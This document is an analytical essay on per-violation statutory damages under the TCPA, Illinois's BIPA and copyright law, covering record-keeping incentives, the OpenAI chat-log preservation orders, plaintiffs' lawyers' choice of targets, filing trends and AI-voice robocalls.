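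Courts let a few claims proceed. In June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed one based on 105 unwanted texts promoting a company's "AI" trading signals, because the plaintiff could not be expected to know how the sender's equipment worked. TCPAWorld predicts that the company will eventually win, after spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on its defense. The cost of a successful defense can therefore give companies a reason to be careful even when the law probably permits what they do.

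*Duguid* also left some doubt about whether equipment counts as an autodialer if it could generate random numbers but doesn't. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is an Autodialer (Part II)?* (2021) notes that three federal appeals courts had considered what a device could do at the time of the call, while three others had considered what it did. A cautious company may therefore want to remove any number generator from its software, even though this would not reduce the number of calls people receive. The same analysis warns that when a law defines equipment by a specific technology, Congress may have to amend the law whenever callers find a new technology.

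The TCPA's rule on recorded messages is harder to design around because it depends on what the recipient hears. In May 2026 a federal judge in New Jersey ruled on a claim against a real estate agent who had used a dialing platform to call a man at home. The agent cited *Collins* to argue that the platform was not an autodialer. The judge found this irrelevant to a claim about recorded voices, but dismissed the claim because the man had heard only the agent's live voice. To avoid the rule, a company has to pay someone to talk, which costs far more than having someone click a button and limits how many people the company can call.

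## Why liability can encourage or discourage record-keeping

Suppose a retailer plays a recorded advertisement to 100,000 mobile phones and keeps a record of each call's number and time, along with the customer's consent form. If a customer sues under the TCPA, the retailer can produce the form and defeat the claim. But if the form that every customer signed is defective, the plaintiffs' lawyers can use the same records to show that the retailer made 100,000 unlawful calls and to identify the people it called.

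Whether the file is worth keeping depends on how likely the forms are to be defective. Suppose the retailer puts that chance at 10% and would settle for $5 million if they were. Its expected loss from keeping the file is then $500,000. Without the file, it could not prove that anyone had consented, but lawyers might be unable to assemble a class. If only 200 people sued individually for $500 each, the retailer would pay $100,000. It would therefore save money by keeping no records, even though its calls were probably lawful. This example exaggerates the temptation, because phone carriers and dialing vendors often have their own call records, which plaintiffs can demand.

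### Proving consent

Courts generally treat consent under the TCPA as a defense, so the company has to prove it, and a dated record can settle the matter. Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026), a law firm's digest of recent cases, describes a suit by John Anderson, who accused a finance company of calling him after he withdrew his consent. Anderson could not remember exactly when he had withdrawn it. The company's records showed that he did so on January 23, 2025, and that it called him only four times afterward, each time dialing by hand. A federal court in Texas ruled for the company in January 2026.

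Companies that collect phone numbers online can buy more detailed proof, called a consent certificate, from an outside vendor whose software records the visit to the web page. The certificate typically contains the page's address, the time, the visitor's internet address, and a record of what the page displayed and what the visitor clicked. It is good evidence that somebody agreed, but that person may have typed in a stranger's number.

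The do-not-call defense for companies with reasonable procedures depends even more on paperwork. The statute, which a federal court in North Carolina quoted in *Hill v. InvestorPlace Media, LLC* (2024), requires a company to have "implemented" its procedures as well as established them. Under the FCC's rules, a company that calls someone on the national registry must show that the call was an error and that it routinely does the following:

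- follows written procedures
- trains its staff in them
- keeps a list of people it may not call
- checks numbers against a copy of the registry no more than 31 days old, and documents this process

A company that did all this without keeping records would struggle to prove it. The defense also makes it safer to record mistakes, because the law excuses errors by companies with sound procedures.

### What an opt-out log can prove

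An opt-out log typically records who asked a company to stop contacting them, when, in what words, and what the company did next. In *Juarez v. BJ Acquisition*, a proposed class action in California, the plaintiff said he had replied to marketing texts "with a stop instruction" but kept getting them. The company produced his reply, "Don't text me anymore," and pointed out that it had told him to text the word STOP. In May 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe, the judge found "ample and persuasive support" for the company's position but refused to dismiss the case because he could not consider the message at that stage. He invited the company to seek an early judgment on the evidence, or sanctions against the plaintiff for leaving his message out of the complaint.

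Steptoe, which writes from the defendants' side, says most companies settle before a judge can look at such evidence. If so, a good log saves them less than they might hope. The log in *Juarez* could also hurt the company. It shows that the company received the message "Don't text me anymore," which most people would understand. A judge who thought the request clear enough could use the log to count the texts that followed.

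Jesse Watkins alleged in a class action that he texted "Stop" to a company and received an automated acknowledgment within seconds. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas refused to dismiss the case. The acknowledgment may help Watkins, because a company that sent one can hardly argue that it misunderstood the request.

### Identifying the class

Poor records can protect a company if they prevent lawyers from working out who belongs in a class action. Brian Lyngaas, a dentist, sued the health data company IQVIA over unsolicited fax advertisements. In December 2025, a federal court in Pennsylvania refused to certify a class because he had no reliable way to identify its members. Kelley Drye reports that the court called his expert's testimony "spurious at best." The ruling depended on the expert's method, so it isn't evidence that IQVIA avoided keeping records, but another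 company could conclude that not having a list of recipients may save it millions of dollars. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether plaintiffs need a practical way to identify every member before a class is certified, and the one that covers Illinois does not require it.

Incomplete consent records may not give an employer the same protection. Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row* reports that a federal judge in Illinois certified BIPA classes against Universal Intermodal Services and its affiliates even though some members might have signed consent forms. Valid forms could still defeat those workers' claims later. Each form could save an employer $1,000, so it has reason to keep whatever forms it has, but it can't count on them to prevent a class action.

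A dispute over consent can keep a court from certifying a class. Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2025) describes a California case in which Paul Sapan complained of seven unwanted calls and the company relied on consent given by clicking on a website. The judge refused to certify a do-not-call class because Sapan's circumstantial evidence that he had not consented did not show that his claim was typical of other class members' claims.

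### Duties to destroy and to preserve

BIPA requires a company to follow its own schedule for destroying biometric data unless a court issues a warrant or subpoena. This duty covers a worker's fingerprint, but not the signed release or records of when the worker clocked in. An employer can therefore delete the fingerprint and keep the release as proof of consent.

Once a company expects a lawsuit, however, it must stop deleting relevant evidence, even if its routine schedule calls for deletion. BIPA may therefore require an employer facing a suit over fingerprints to delete the same data it has to preserve. BIPA's exception to the deletion requirement mentions only a court's warrant or subpoena, so the employer would be wise to ask the judge for instructions before deleting anything.

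If a company loses electronic evidence because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the evidence cannot be replaced, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can impose the harshest measures, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavorable, only after finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the records. These rules cover only records that were created, so a company that never creates a log is safer under them than one that creates a log and deletes it after the duty to preserve it has begun.

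### ChatGPT conversations as evidence

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers also sued. They wanted ChatGPT's stored records of users' conversations, called output logs, to find out how often it reproduced their articles. Copyright law sets statutory damages per work, so a log showing a thousand copies of one article would not multiply the award, but it could prove infringement and show how common it was.

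In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs. But on May 13 *Order* (Wang 2025) directed the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI replied that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. In a second *Order* (Wang 2025), three days later, the judge explained that the deleted conversations might be different, because a user who had found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT could hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. Such deletions could greatly change what a sample shows. Suppose 100 in every million conversations reproduce articles, and users delete 60% of those but only 10% of the rest. The surviving logs would contain about 44 such conversations per million.

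In its June objection, OpenAI (2025) called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and said it had to abandon its commitment to let users control whether it kept their conversations. The broad duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and preserve those of certain accounts. The agreement exempted requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

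Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. In a November filing, OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the publishers' claims. It had proposed searching for the relevant conversations itself. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that a higher-ranking judge, Sidney Stein, upheld Wang's decision in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered the company in March to hand over another 88 million logs. These dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted books and articles.

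The publishers asked the court in July to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations, some of them after the May 2025 order. They also say OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs when it already had tools to do so. Some of these tools came from Project Giraffe, which the plaintiffs describe as an effort to identify and block infringing outputs (Moreno, 2026, *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit*). The publishers want the court to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" reproduction of their work, and to forbid OpenAI from arguing otherwise.

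An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the publishers of trying to invade users' privacy, according to Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that in August the company defended the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent on the process. Wang had already found that an OpenAI witness was not properly prepared to testify, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), a much narrower finding than the publishers want.

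Other developers might respond to the case by building systems that can pause deletion and find relevant conversations quickly. Or they might instead keep fewer conversations, which would reduce both their legal costs and the risk to their users' privacy.

### Whether to log a safety filter's failures

Suppose a chatbot has a filter that should block instructions for making explosives. Each year the filter misses 1,000 answers it should have blocked, and each does an average of $100 of harm to other people. For $20,000 a year, the developer could have a slower, more accurate model review conversations afterward and log every failure. Engineers could use the log to reduce the failures to 600 a year, which would prevent $40,000 of harm. For society, the log is therefore worth its cost. These figures are invented, so the argument that follows is reasoning about incentives, not evidence of how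 developers behave. The OpenAI orders do support one premise of the argument, that plaintiffs will seek a developer's logs and courts may order the developer to produce them.

Suppose a developer owes $1,000 for each failure that plaintiffs can prove. Without a log, plaintiffs might prove 50 of 1,000 failures from conversations that users had saved, and the developer would pay $50,000. If a log helped the developer reduce the failures to 600 but let plaintiffs prove all of them, the developer would pay $600,000 plus the cost of the log. Doubling the damages per failure would double the increase in damages from keeping the log, from $550,000 to $1.1 million. Higher damages therefore strengthen the incentive not to look for failures, unless looking for them prevents nearly all of them. At $1,000 per failure, the log would save the developer money only if it reduced the failures to fewer than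 30.

A court could presume that a developer without a log had as many failures as the plaintiffs' expert estimates. If the estimate is 1,000, the developer would owe $1 million without a log, so it would prefer to keep one. An estimate below 620 would not be enough to make it prefer that. The presumption could be unfair to a small developer that cannot afford the reviewing model. The finding that the publishers want against OpenAI would work similarly, but it rests on the alleged loss of logs that existed. The presumption would also apply to a developer that never made any.

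If the developer owed 80% less for each failure it reported, 600 failures would cost it $120,000. The log would bring the total to $140,000, still more than the $50,000 it would pay by staying ignorant. For reporting to cost less, the reduction would have to exceed 95%, and the developer would then pay less than $50 for each $100 of harm, too little to make it fix the filter properly. A smaller reduction could work alongside the presumption. Either way, the reduction would have to apply in private lawsuits, or each report would help plaintiffs sue for the full amount.

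A statute could require the log, but the developer would still save $570,000 by disobeying. If inspectors caught one offender in four, the penalty would have to exceed $2.28 million to make disobeying unprofitable. Lawmakers could use a much smaller penalty if they barred plaintiffs from using the log in court, but victims would then lose their best evidence. A developer could also technically comply while recording few failures, by defining failures narrowly or choosing a reviewing model that misses most of them.

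The table assumes a $3 million penalty for failing to keep a mandatory log.

| Rule | Cost without a log | Cost with a log | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per proven failure | $50,000 | $620,000 | No log |
| Presumption of 1,000 failures | $1 million | $620,000 | Log |
| 80% reduction for reported failures | $50,000 | $140,000 | No log |
| Mandatory log | $800,000 | $620,000 | Log |

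These totals leave out the log's other uses, such as catching malicious users and improving the product. A developer that valued those uses at more than $570,000 a year would keep the log under all four rules. OpenAI stored billions of conversations before Wang ordered it to preserve the rest, which suggests that these uses can be valuable. But OpenAI and other developers may not record their own safety failures as thoroughly, since those records are more likely to help a plaintiff.

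## Who sues, who is sued, and whether violations fall

Good records make a company easier to sue, but they matter only if a lawyer thinks the case is worth bringing. A lawyer who works for a contingency fee looks for many violations, good evidence and a defendant that can pay. Companies that fit this description may not be the ones that do the most harm.

### How a lawyer chooses a case

Suppose a company has committed *N* violations and would pay about *s* for each, but the plaintiffs could collect at most *W* from it. If *p* is the chance of payment, *f* the lawyer's share and *C* the cost of the case, the lawyer's expected profit is

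*f* × *p* × min(*N* × *s*, *W*) − *C*,

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts.

Suppose a bank made 100,000 prerecorded calls without consent and would settle for $50 per call, or $5 million. If the chance of payment is 60% and the lawyer takes a third, the expected fee is $1 million. The case costs the lawyer $300,000, leaving an expected profit of $700,000. Suppose instead that an overseas fraudster made 50 million calls from disguised numbers. At $50 per call, the claims would total $2.5 billion, but the lawyer sees a 5% chance of finding the caller, and a court could reach at most $200,000 of the fraudster's money. The expected fee is about $3,300, so after spending $300,000 on the case, the lawyer would expect to lose about $297,000.

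The formula therefore predicts that lawyers will mostly sue solvent companies that are easy to trace, even if other callers break the law far more often. Higher statutory damages would not correct this, because they would make the case against the bank more valuable but leave the case against the fraudster worth at most a small share of $200,000.

Lawyers seem to respond to fees when they choose between class actions and individual suits. The TCPA does not make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyer, so lawyers can usually earn a large fee only by settling for a whole class, according to National Law Review (2025). The federal laws on debt collection and credit reporting do make losing defendants pay. According to Shipkevich PLLC's *January 2026 Litigation Update* (2026), 170 of the 219 TCPA suits filed that month, or 78%, were class actions, compared with 10% of debt collection suits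 and 2% of credit reporting suits. The debt collection law also limits class damages, which probably explains part of the difference.

### Banks, debt collectors and hidden callers

The fullest review of whom TCPA plaintiffs sue comes from the legal reform institute of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants to restrict such suits. In *TCPA Litigation Sprawl*, Wahlquist (2017) searched electronic court records, mostly federal, for August 2015 to December 2016 and found 3,121 TCPA suits. Banks and other financial companies were the defendants in 36% of them, debt collectors in 18% and marketing companies in 2%. Citigroup and its affiliates faced 77 suits. Wahlquist, a lawyer at a firm that defends companies, concludes that plaintiffs mostly sue legitimate businesses trying to reach their own customers, and rarely sue the telemarketers who spam millions of strangers.

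This is what the formula predicts, but the figures sort defendants by industry rather than by conduct. A legitimate business can make many unlawful calls. One of the suits Wahlquist lists accused Ocwen, a mortgage company, of placing more than 100 million unauthorized calls to about 1.2 million borrowers, or more than 80 each. Banks and debt collectors also call people constantly. If they make half of all traceable unlawful calls, it isn't surprising that they face half the suits. The review has no count of calls by industry, so it can't show whether lawyers choose banks because they are rich or because they call so much.

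Lawyers do sue cold callers that have money. The largest settlement in Wahlquist's list, $76 million, came from Caribbean Cruise Line, which was accused of offering strangers free cruises in recorded calls. Lawyers also sue some small companies. In a 2016 case, a federal appeals court upheld $16,000 in damages against an Indiana hearing aid company for 32 faxes, while complaining that the TCPA was "nailing the little guy." The plaintiffs' lawyers had obtained the hard drive of a company that sent faxes for many advertisers, and used it to find clients. They had about 100 TCPA suits pending. Such records make each extra suit cheap to bring, so a lawyer can profit from suing advertisers that would not be worth finding one at a time.

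The National Consumer Law Center, a nonprofit that represents low-income consumers, has long defended private suits under the TCPA. It argues that government agencies cannot police billions of calls alone, and that ordinary businesses make many of the calls people don't want. The record of public enforcement supports the first point. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208.4 million in penalties on robocallers since 2015 and collected $6,790. The agency had pursued some of the callers that private lawyers avoid, but it could not collect from them either.

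The Chamber is probably right that private suits seldom reach the worst callers, and the Center is probably right that these suits reach companies that nobody else would. The Chamber's point is a good reason to look for other ways to stop fraudulent calls, such as requiring phone companies to block them, but a weaker reason to let banks call people without consent.

### People who sue again and again

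A few people and law firms bring a large share of the suits. Ten law firms filed 53% of federal TCPA suits from 2020 to 2023, according to *Expanding Litigation Pathways* (Brown, Scott and colleagues, 2024), a later review for the same institute. The ten busiest plaintiffs filed 713 of about 7,000 suits, or about one in ten, and one man brought 155. Six of the ten usually sued without a lawyer, which Senator Hollings had hoped ordinary consumers would do.

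Shipkevich PLLC reports that 506 of the 1,233 people who filed consumer suits in January 2026, or 41%, had sued under consumer laws before. That count covers the debt collection and credit reporting laws as well as the TCPA, which accounted for only 15% of the suits. It also doesn't distinguish people who had sued once before from those who had sued many times.

Critics call such people professional plaintiffs, and some do seem to look for violations. Wahlquist cites press reports of a man who listed more than 20 of his phone numbers as plumbing businesses to attract calls, and of another who may have made $800,000 from his suits. One law firm offered an app called "Block Calls, Get Cash," which sent the firm users' call records so it could look for companies to sue.

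People who keep records and know how to sue can help deter telemarketers from calling numbers without checking for consent. Police use decoys for the same reason. But a decoy number is useful only if it attracts the same callers as ordinary numbers do. Someone who advertises a fictitious plumbing business may attract suppliers who have good reason to think they are calling a plumber, and suing those suppliers does little to protect people at home from unwanted calls.

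### Employers and their time clocks

BIPA plaintiffs mostly sue employers. Harger (2023), in *Who Benefits from BIPA?*, searched a legal database in November 2022 and found 677 BIPA filings in state and federal courts. She reports that 88% of them were disputes over workplace time clocks. Harger is an economist at the Chamber of Progress, a trade group for technology companies, which have paid some of the largest BIPA settlements.

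The 88% is probably too high. Harger identified 121 separate consumer cases that did not involve time clocks. That is 18% of 677, which would leave at most 82% for time clocks. She removed duplicates before counting the consumer cases but not before calculating the 88%, which should have made the consumer share look smaller.

Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) found a more even split in *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation*. They work for the litigation consultancy Analysis Group and had a team read 909 federal cases from January 2015 to September 2024. Workers brought 58% and consumers 42%. The main reason for the difference is probably that the study left out state courts, where most time clock cases stay because the workers and the employer are both in Illinois. In Harger's data, slightly more than half of the consumer cases were in federal court.

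Both studies support the part of the prediction about evidence. An employer's payroll lists everyone who used the clock, and the workers know that the clock scanned them. Someone whose face appears in a stranger's photograph may never find out. Fensom and colleagues also suggest that workers may sue more because they are less free than consumers to refuse a scan. Both explanations could be true, and the data can't distinguish between them.

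The prediction about ability to pay is less accurate, since many of the employers were small or midsize manufacturers. But some lawyers pursued a larger target, the companies that supplied the employers' technology. Of the 240 cases that Fensom and colleagues assigned to manufacturing, 100 concerned makers of computer equipment, mostly companies that sell biometric technology. A company that supplies time clocks to hundreds of employers may have scanned far more people than any one of those employers. Kronos, one such supplier, settled for $15.3 million.

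The pattern of suits also depends on whom the law covers. Iris scans made up 13% of the biometric identification in use between 2004 and 2016, but only 1% of the federal cases involved them. Fensom and colleagues attribute this to the heavy use of iris scanners by governments, which BIPA exempts. So the low number of suits doesn't show that iris scanners are used with special care.

### Who gets the money

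Harger found that law firms received an average of $11.5 million per case from eight consumer settlements, while individuals received an average of $506. These averages make the lawyers' share look larger than it was, because they compare a whole firm with one member of a class that may contain millions. The lawyers usually received between 20% and 40% of the settlement fund. In the Facebook case, which accounted for $650 million of the roughly $900 million in all eight settlements, the agreement limited their share to 20%.

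In another way, the $506 figure makes the settlements look too generous, because it covers only people who filed a claim. Harger cites court papers that give a typical claims rate of 9% in BIPA cases. If a settlement pays $506 to each of the 9% who claim, the average for the whole class is about $46. She had to assume that rate to estimate the payment in one of the eight cases. She also found that 57% of the consumer cases ended in dismissal, though some of those dismissals probably followed private settlements that the courts did not record.

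Law professor Jason Scott Johnston makes a broader attack in *High Cost, Little Compensation, No Harm to Deter* (2017), a study of consumer class actions in the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois, which includes Chicago. He thinks the suits are expensive, compensate people poorly, and often punish conduct that did no harm.

Defenders of class actions reply that poor compensation doesn't matter for deterrence. If a company pays $10 million for making unlawful calls, it has the same reason to stop whether the money goes to the people it called, to their lawyers or to a charity. This is correct and answers Johnston's second complaint, but it doesn't answer the third, because deterring harmless conduct has drawbacks and no benefit.

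The reply also assumes that the company would have avoided the payment by obeying the law. A company's incentive to take care is the difference between what it expects to pay if it is careless and what it expects to pay if it is careful. Suppose a careless company has a 10% chance of a suit that costs it $1 million, and a careful company has a 6% chance of a suit that costs it $500,000, mostly in legal fees. Their expected costs are $100,000 and $30,000, so a company would spend up to $70,000 to become careful. If lawyers sued both kinds of company equally often, and both settled for the same amount to avoid a trial, being careful would save a company nothing. The payments could be just as large, but they would only discourage companies from staying in business.

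None of these studies measured that difference. To do so, Harger or Johnston would have needed to know which defendants had broken the law, and a settlement usually leaves that undecided.

### What filing counts measure

TCPA class actions nearly doubled in 2025. TCPAWorld's *TCPA AVALANCHE* (2025), using figures from the lawsuit-tracking company WebRecon, counted 1,807 in the first ten months, up from 915 in the same months of 2024. The growth continued into 2026, and TCPAWorld's *APRIL TCPA FILINGS OFF THE CHART* (2026) reported a monthly record in April. By the end of May, plaintiffs had filed 1,072 class actions, 26% more than a year earlier, according to TCPAWorld's *HEAT WAVE* (2026). TCPAWorld's *BALANCED OUT?* (2026) then reported a small drop in June, and TCPAWorld's *WOAH TCPA CLASS ACTIONS DOWN MASSIVELY IN JULY* (2026) reported a much larger one in July.

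| TCPA class actions | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 184 | 255 | +39% |
| May | 159 | 216 | +36% |
| June | 202 | 191 | −5% |
| July | 198 | 108 | −45% |
| January to July | 1,250 | 1,371 | +10% |

Companies are very unlikely to have made 45% fewer unlawful calls in July. TCPAWorld suggests several other causes for the drop in filings, including confusion over whether the do-not-call rules cover texts, judges' demands that lawyers justify their suits, and the poor health of one plaintiffs' lawyer. Even the last is plausible, because so few firms bring so many of the suits. By late August, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois had ruled that people cannot sue over texts under the do-not-call rules, according to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026). That ruling may reduce filings further without reducing the number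 of texts companies send.

The earlier rise does not show that companies were behaving worse, either, because something seems to have increased consumer litigation in general. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) reports that from January to April 2026, TCPA suits of all kinds rose 28% from the year before, while debt collection suits rose 18% and credit reporting suits 45%. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* describes a report's forecast that artificial intelligence tools will prompt still more disputes.

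The number of suits is the number of violations multiplied by the chance that a violation leads to a suit. If violations fall by half while that chance triples, suits rise by 50%. Changes in the law can alter that chance quickly, and filings have risen or fallen sharply after five such changes. Wahlquist counted TCPA suits for 17 months before and after a broad FCC interpretation of the Act. Brown and colleagues cover the years around *Duguid*, the Supreme Court decision that narrowed the autodialer rule, and the months around a 2023 amendment that made it harder to sue under Florida's telemarketing law. Fensom and colleagues cover the period around *Rosenbach*, which let people sue under BIPA without proof of injury. For the 2024 limit on BIPA damages, *Illinois’ Biometric Law Update leads to Dramatic Drop in Lawsuit Filings* quotes figures from the law firm Duane Morris. A manufacturers'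 association that had lobbied for the limit published the article.

| Change in the law | Suits before | Suits after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC interprets the TCPA broadly, 2015 | 2,127 in 17 months | 3,121 in 17 months | +47% |
| *Rosenbach*, 2019 (federal BIPA suits) | 12 in 2018 | 173 in 2020 | 14 times as many |
| *Duguid*, 2021 (federal TCPA suits) | 2,427 in 2020 | 1,428 in 2022 | −41% |
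| Florida narrows its telemarketing law, 2023 | 147 in 145 days | 70 in 220 days | −69% per day |
| Illinois limits BIPA damages, 2024 | 427 in 2024 | 150 in 2025 | −65% |

Suits increased each time the law became more favorable to plaintiffs and decreased each time it became less favorable, which is strong evidence that lawyers respond to the value of a claim. Filings would therefore be a misleading measure of compliance. The drop in the last row came after BIPA had become cheaper to violate, when employers had less reason to comply.

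The last drop in suits could have several causes. Claims were worth less after the amendment. Some lawyers may have hurried to file in 2024 before the legislature acted, inflating that year's count. Plaintiffs have five years to sue under BIPA, so claims over old time clocks were expiring. Employers had also seen years of expensive suits and may have started collecting signed releases. Only this last explanation would be a success for deterrence. The manufacturers' association credits the amendment, and the timing supports it, but a drop in suits after a cut in damages doesn't show how many workers signed a release.

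### Robocalls and complaints

Brown and colleagues use the number of robocalls to argue that lawsuits don't protect consumers. Florida passed its telemarketing law in 2021, with damages of up to $1,500 per violation. Robocalls in the state still rose 17%, from 3.75 billion in 2020 to 4.39 billion in 2023. The researchers concede that it is hard to link one law to the total number of calls, but suggest that such laws "may just be providing a payday for lawyers."

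National figures weaken even this cautious conclusion. YouMail, a company that makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 46 billion robocalls in 2020 and 55 billion in 2023, an increase of about 20%. Robocalls therefore grew slightly more slowly in Florida than in the country as a whole. The gap is too small to credit to the law, but these figures are hardly evidence that the law failed.

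Complaints about unwanted calls to the Federal Trade Commission, which runs the national do-not-call registry, fell from about 5 million in the 2021 fiscal year to about 2 million in 2024, while YouMail's estimate of robocalls rose slightly. People may have been getting fewer of the calls that annoy them most, or phone companies may have blocked more calls before anyone heard them. People may also have stopped bothering to complain.

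Neither series measures violations. YouMail's total includes lawful calls, such as a pharmacy's reminders to patients who agreed to them, and people can complain about lawful calls. More importantly, both series combine callers who have reason to fear a lawsuit with callers who don't. Suppose traceable companies make 10 billion unlawful calls a year and hidden callers make 20 billion. If the companies cut their calls to 6 billion because of lawsuits while the hidden callers increase theirs to 28 billion, the total rises from 30 billion to 34 billion. The lawsuits would have prevented 4 billion calls, even though both lawsuits and robocalls may be at record levels.

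These numbers are invented, and the real ones might show no deterrence. But they illustrate why the persistence of robocalls is weak evidence against private suits. Fraudulent callers would probably ignore damages of $5,000 per call just as they ignore $500.

### Enforcement by the state of Texas

Only the state attorney general can enforce Texas's biometric law. Like BIPA, it requires companies to get people's consent before capturing their fingerprints or face geometry, although the consent need not be in writing. A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation.

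Texas first sued under the law in February 2022, more than a decade after it took effect. It sued Meta over the same photo-tagging software that had led to Facebook's settlement in Illinois, and Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years. Google agreed to pay the state $1.375 billion in May 2025, though that settlement also covered claims over location tracking and private browsing.

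Meta paid similar amounts per resident in the two states, about $45 for each of Texas's 31 million residents and about $51 for each of Illinois's 12.8 million. Much of the Illinois money went to people who filed claims, while the Texas money went to the state. For Meta, the main difference was that it paid in Illinois several years earlier.

An attorney general doesn't depend on contingency fees and could pursue offenders that private lawyers would find unprofitable to sue. But Texas began with Meta and Google, two of the richest companies in the world, which private lawyers had already sued in Illinois. That may have been sensible, since both companies held data on millions of people, but public enforcement of the Texas law has not yet reached the defendants that private suits miss. A Texas factory with 200 workers and a fingerprint clock has had much less reason to worry about being sued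 than a similar factory in Illinois, though whether that is a weakness depends on how much harm the clock does.

Google withholds the doorbell feature only in Illinois, even though the Texas law also covers face geometry. This suggests that private suits have some effect beyond that of public enforcement. Google may have judged a suit by Texas less likely than a class action. The two laws are also worded differently, so the evidence is not conclusive.

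### Mass arbitration

Companies can try to avoid class actions by putting an arbitration clause in their terms of service. Customers who accept it agree to bring disputes one at a time before a private arbitrator. Few people would do this for $500 or $1,000, so these clauses protected companies well for many years.

Lawyers responded with mass arbitration, in which one firm files thousands of individual claims at once. The company usually has to pay most of the arbitration fees, and it owes them for each claim before anyone decides whether the claim is valid. In *Wallrich v. Samsung*, more than 35,000 people brought BIPA claims over face data on their Samsung phones, and the arbitration organization billed Samsung more than $4 million in initial fees. Samsung refused to pay. A trial judge ordered it to, but a federal appeals court reversed that order in July 2024 because the claimants had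 not proved that they had arbitration agreements with Samsung.

The fees came to about $115 per claim, which is more than Facebook paid per person to settle its BIPA case. Mass arbitration can therefore restore much of the pressure that an arbitration clause removes. But the fees are a poor incentive to take care, because a company owes them whether or not it broke the law. They give it a stronger reason to rewrite its arbitration clause than to ask for consent.

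### A comparison that could identify deterrence

To find out whether private suits reduce violations, researchers would have to measure the violations directly, in a place where people can sue and a similar place where they can't. Illinois and Texas are a promising pair for biometric data. Many employers operate in both states and use the same time clocks. Researchers could ask workers at these companies whether anyone had sought their consent before the first scan, and compare those hired before *Rosenbach* with those hired after it. The effect of the decision would be roughly

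(*I*₂ − *I*₁) − (*T*₂ − *T*₁),

where *I* and *T* are the shares of workers asked for consent in Illinois and Texas, before (1) and after (2) the decision.

Suppose the share rose from 20% to 80% in Illinois and from 20% to 35% in Texas. The 15-point rise in Texas shows how much the Illinois share might have risen anyway, for example because people had become more worried about privacy. Subtracting it from the 60-point rise in Illinois leaves an effect of 45 points. The period after the decision should end before February 2022, when the suit against Meta gave Texas employers their own reason to worry. Researchers would also need to count separately the employers that stopped using fingerprint clocks, since they avoided BIPA instead of complying with it.

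The main weakness of this comparison is that a company might introduce the same consent form in every state because of the risk of being sued in Illinois. Consent would then rise in Texas too, and the comparison would understate the effect of the suits. Limiting the comparison to employers that operate in only one state could check for this.

Researchers could measure sales calls using phone numbers that belong to nobody. A team at North Carolina State University monitored more than 66,000 unused phone lines for eleven months and published its results in 2020, so the method is practical. Researchers could put unused numbers from several states on the do-not-call registry, record every sales call, and try to trace the callers. When one of those states next created or restricted a right to sue, they could compare the calls it received with those in neighboring states. If private suits deter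 violations, a new right to sue should reduce the calls that state receives from traceable companies, but not from untraceable ones. A fall in both would point to some other cause, such as better blocking by phone companies.

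## AI products already covered by per-violation laws

AI companies can owe statutory damages under existing laws. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act covers sales calls that use synthetic voices, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act may cover chatbots that edit pictures of faces, and copyright law covers developers' copying of books. California and Oregon also set damages of $1,000 per violation of their rules for companion chatbots. In each area, courts have to decide how to count violations and which of the companies involved owes the damages.

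### Calls in an AI voice

If the law treated a conversational AI system's voice as live, a company could use the system to avoid the TCPA's rule on recorded messages without paying human callers.

In February 2024, the FCC ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The month before, New Hampshire voters had received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Under the ruling, a company that uses an AI-generated voice to call mobile phones needs prior consent, and owes $500 to $1,500 for each call made without it. These damages don't depend on how much harm the call does, so a fraudster who clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money owes the same $500 minimum as a dentist whose AI receptionist calls the wrong patient.

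*McLaughlin* has since weakened the 2024 ruling's authority. The lower courts in that case had treated as binding the FCC's view that the Act does not cover faxes received through an online service. Trial courts must now respect the agency's views but are not bound by them, so a judge hearing a case about an AI call can disagree with the ruling.

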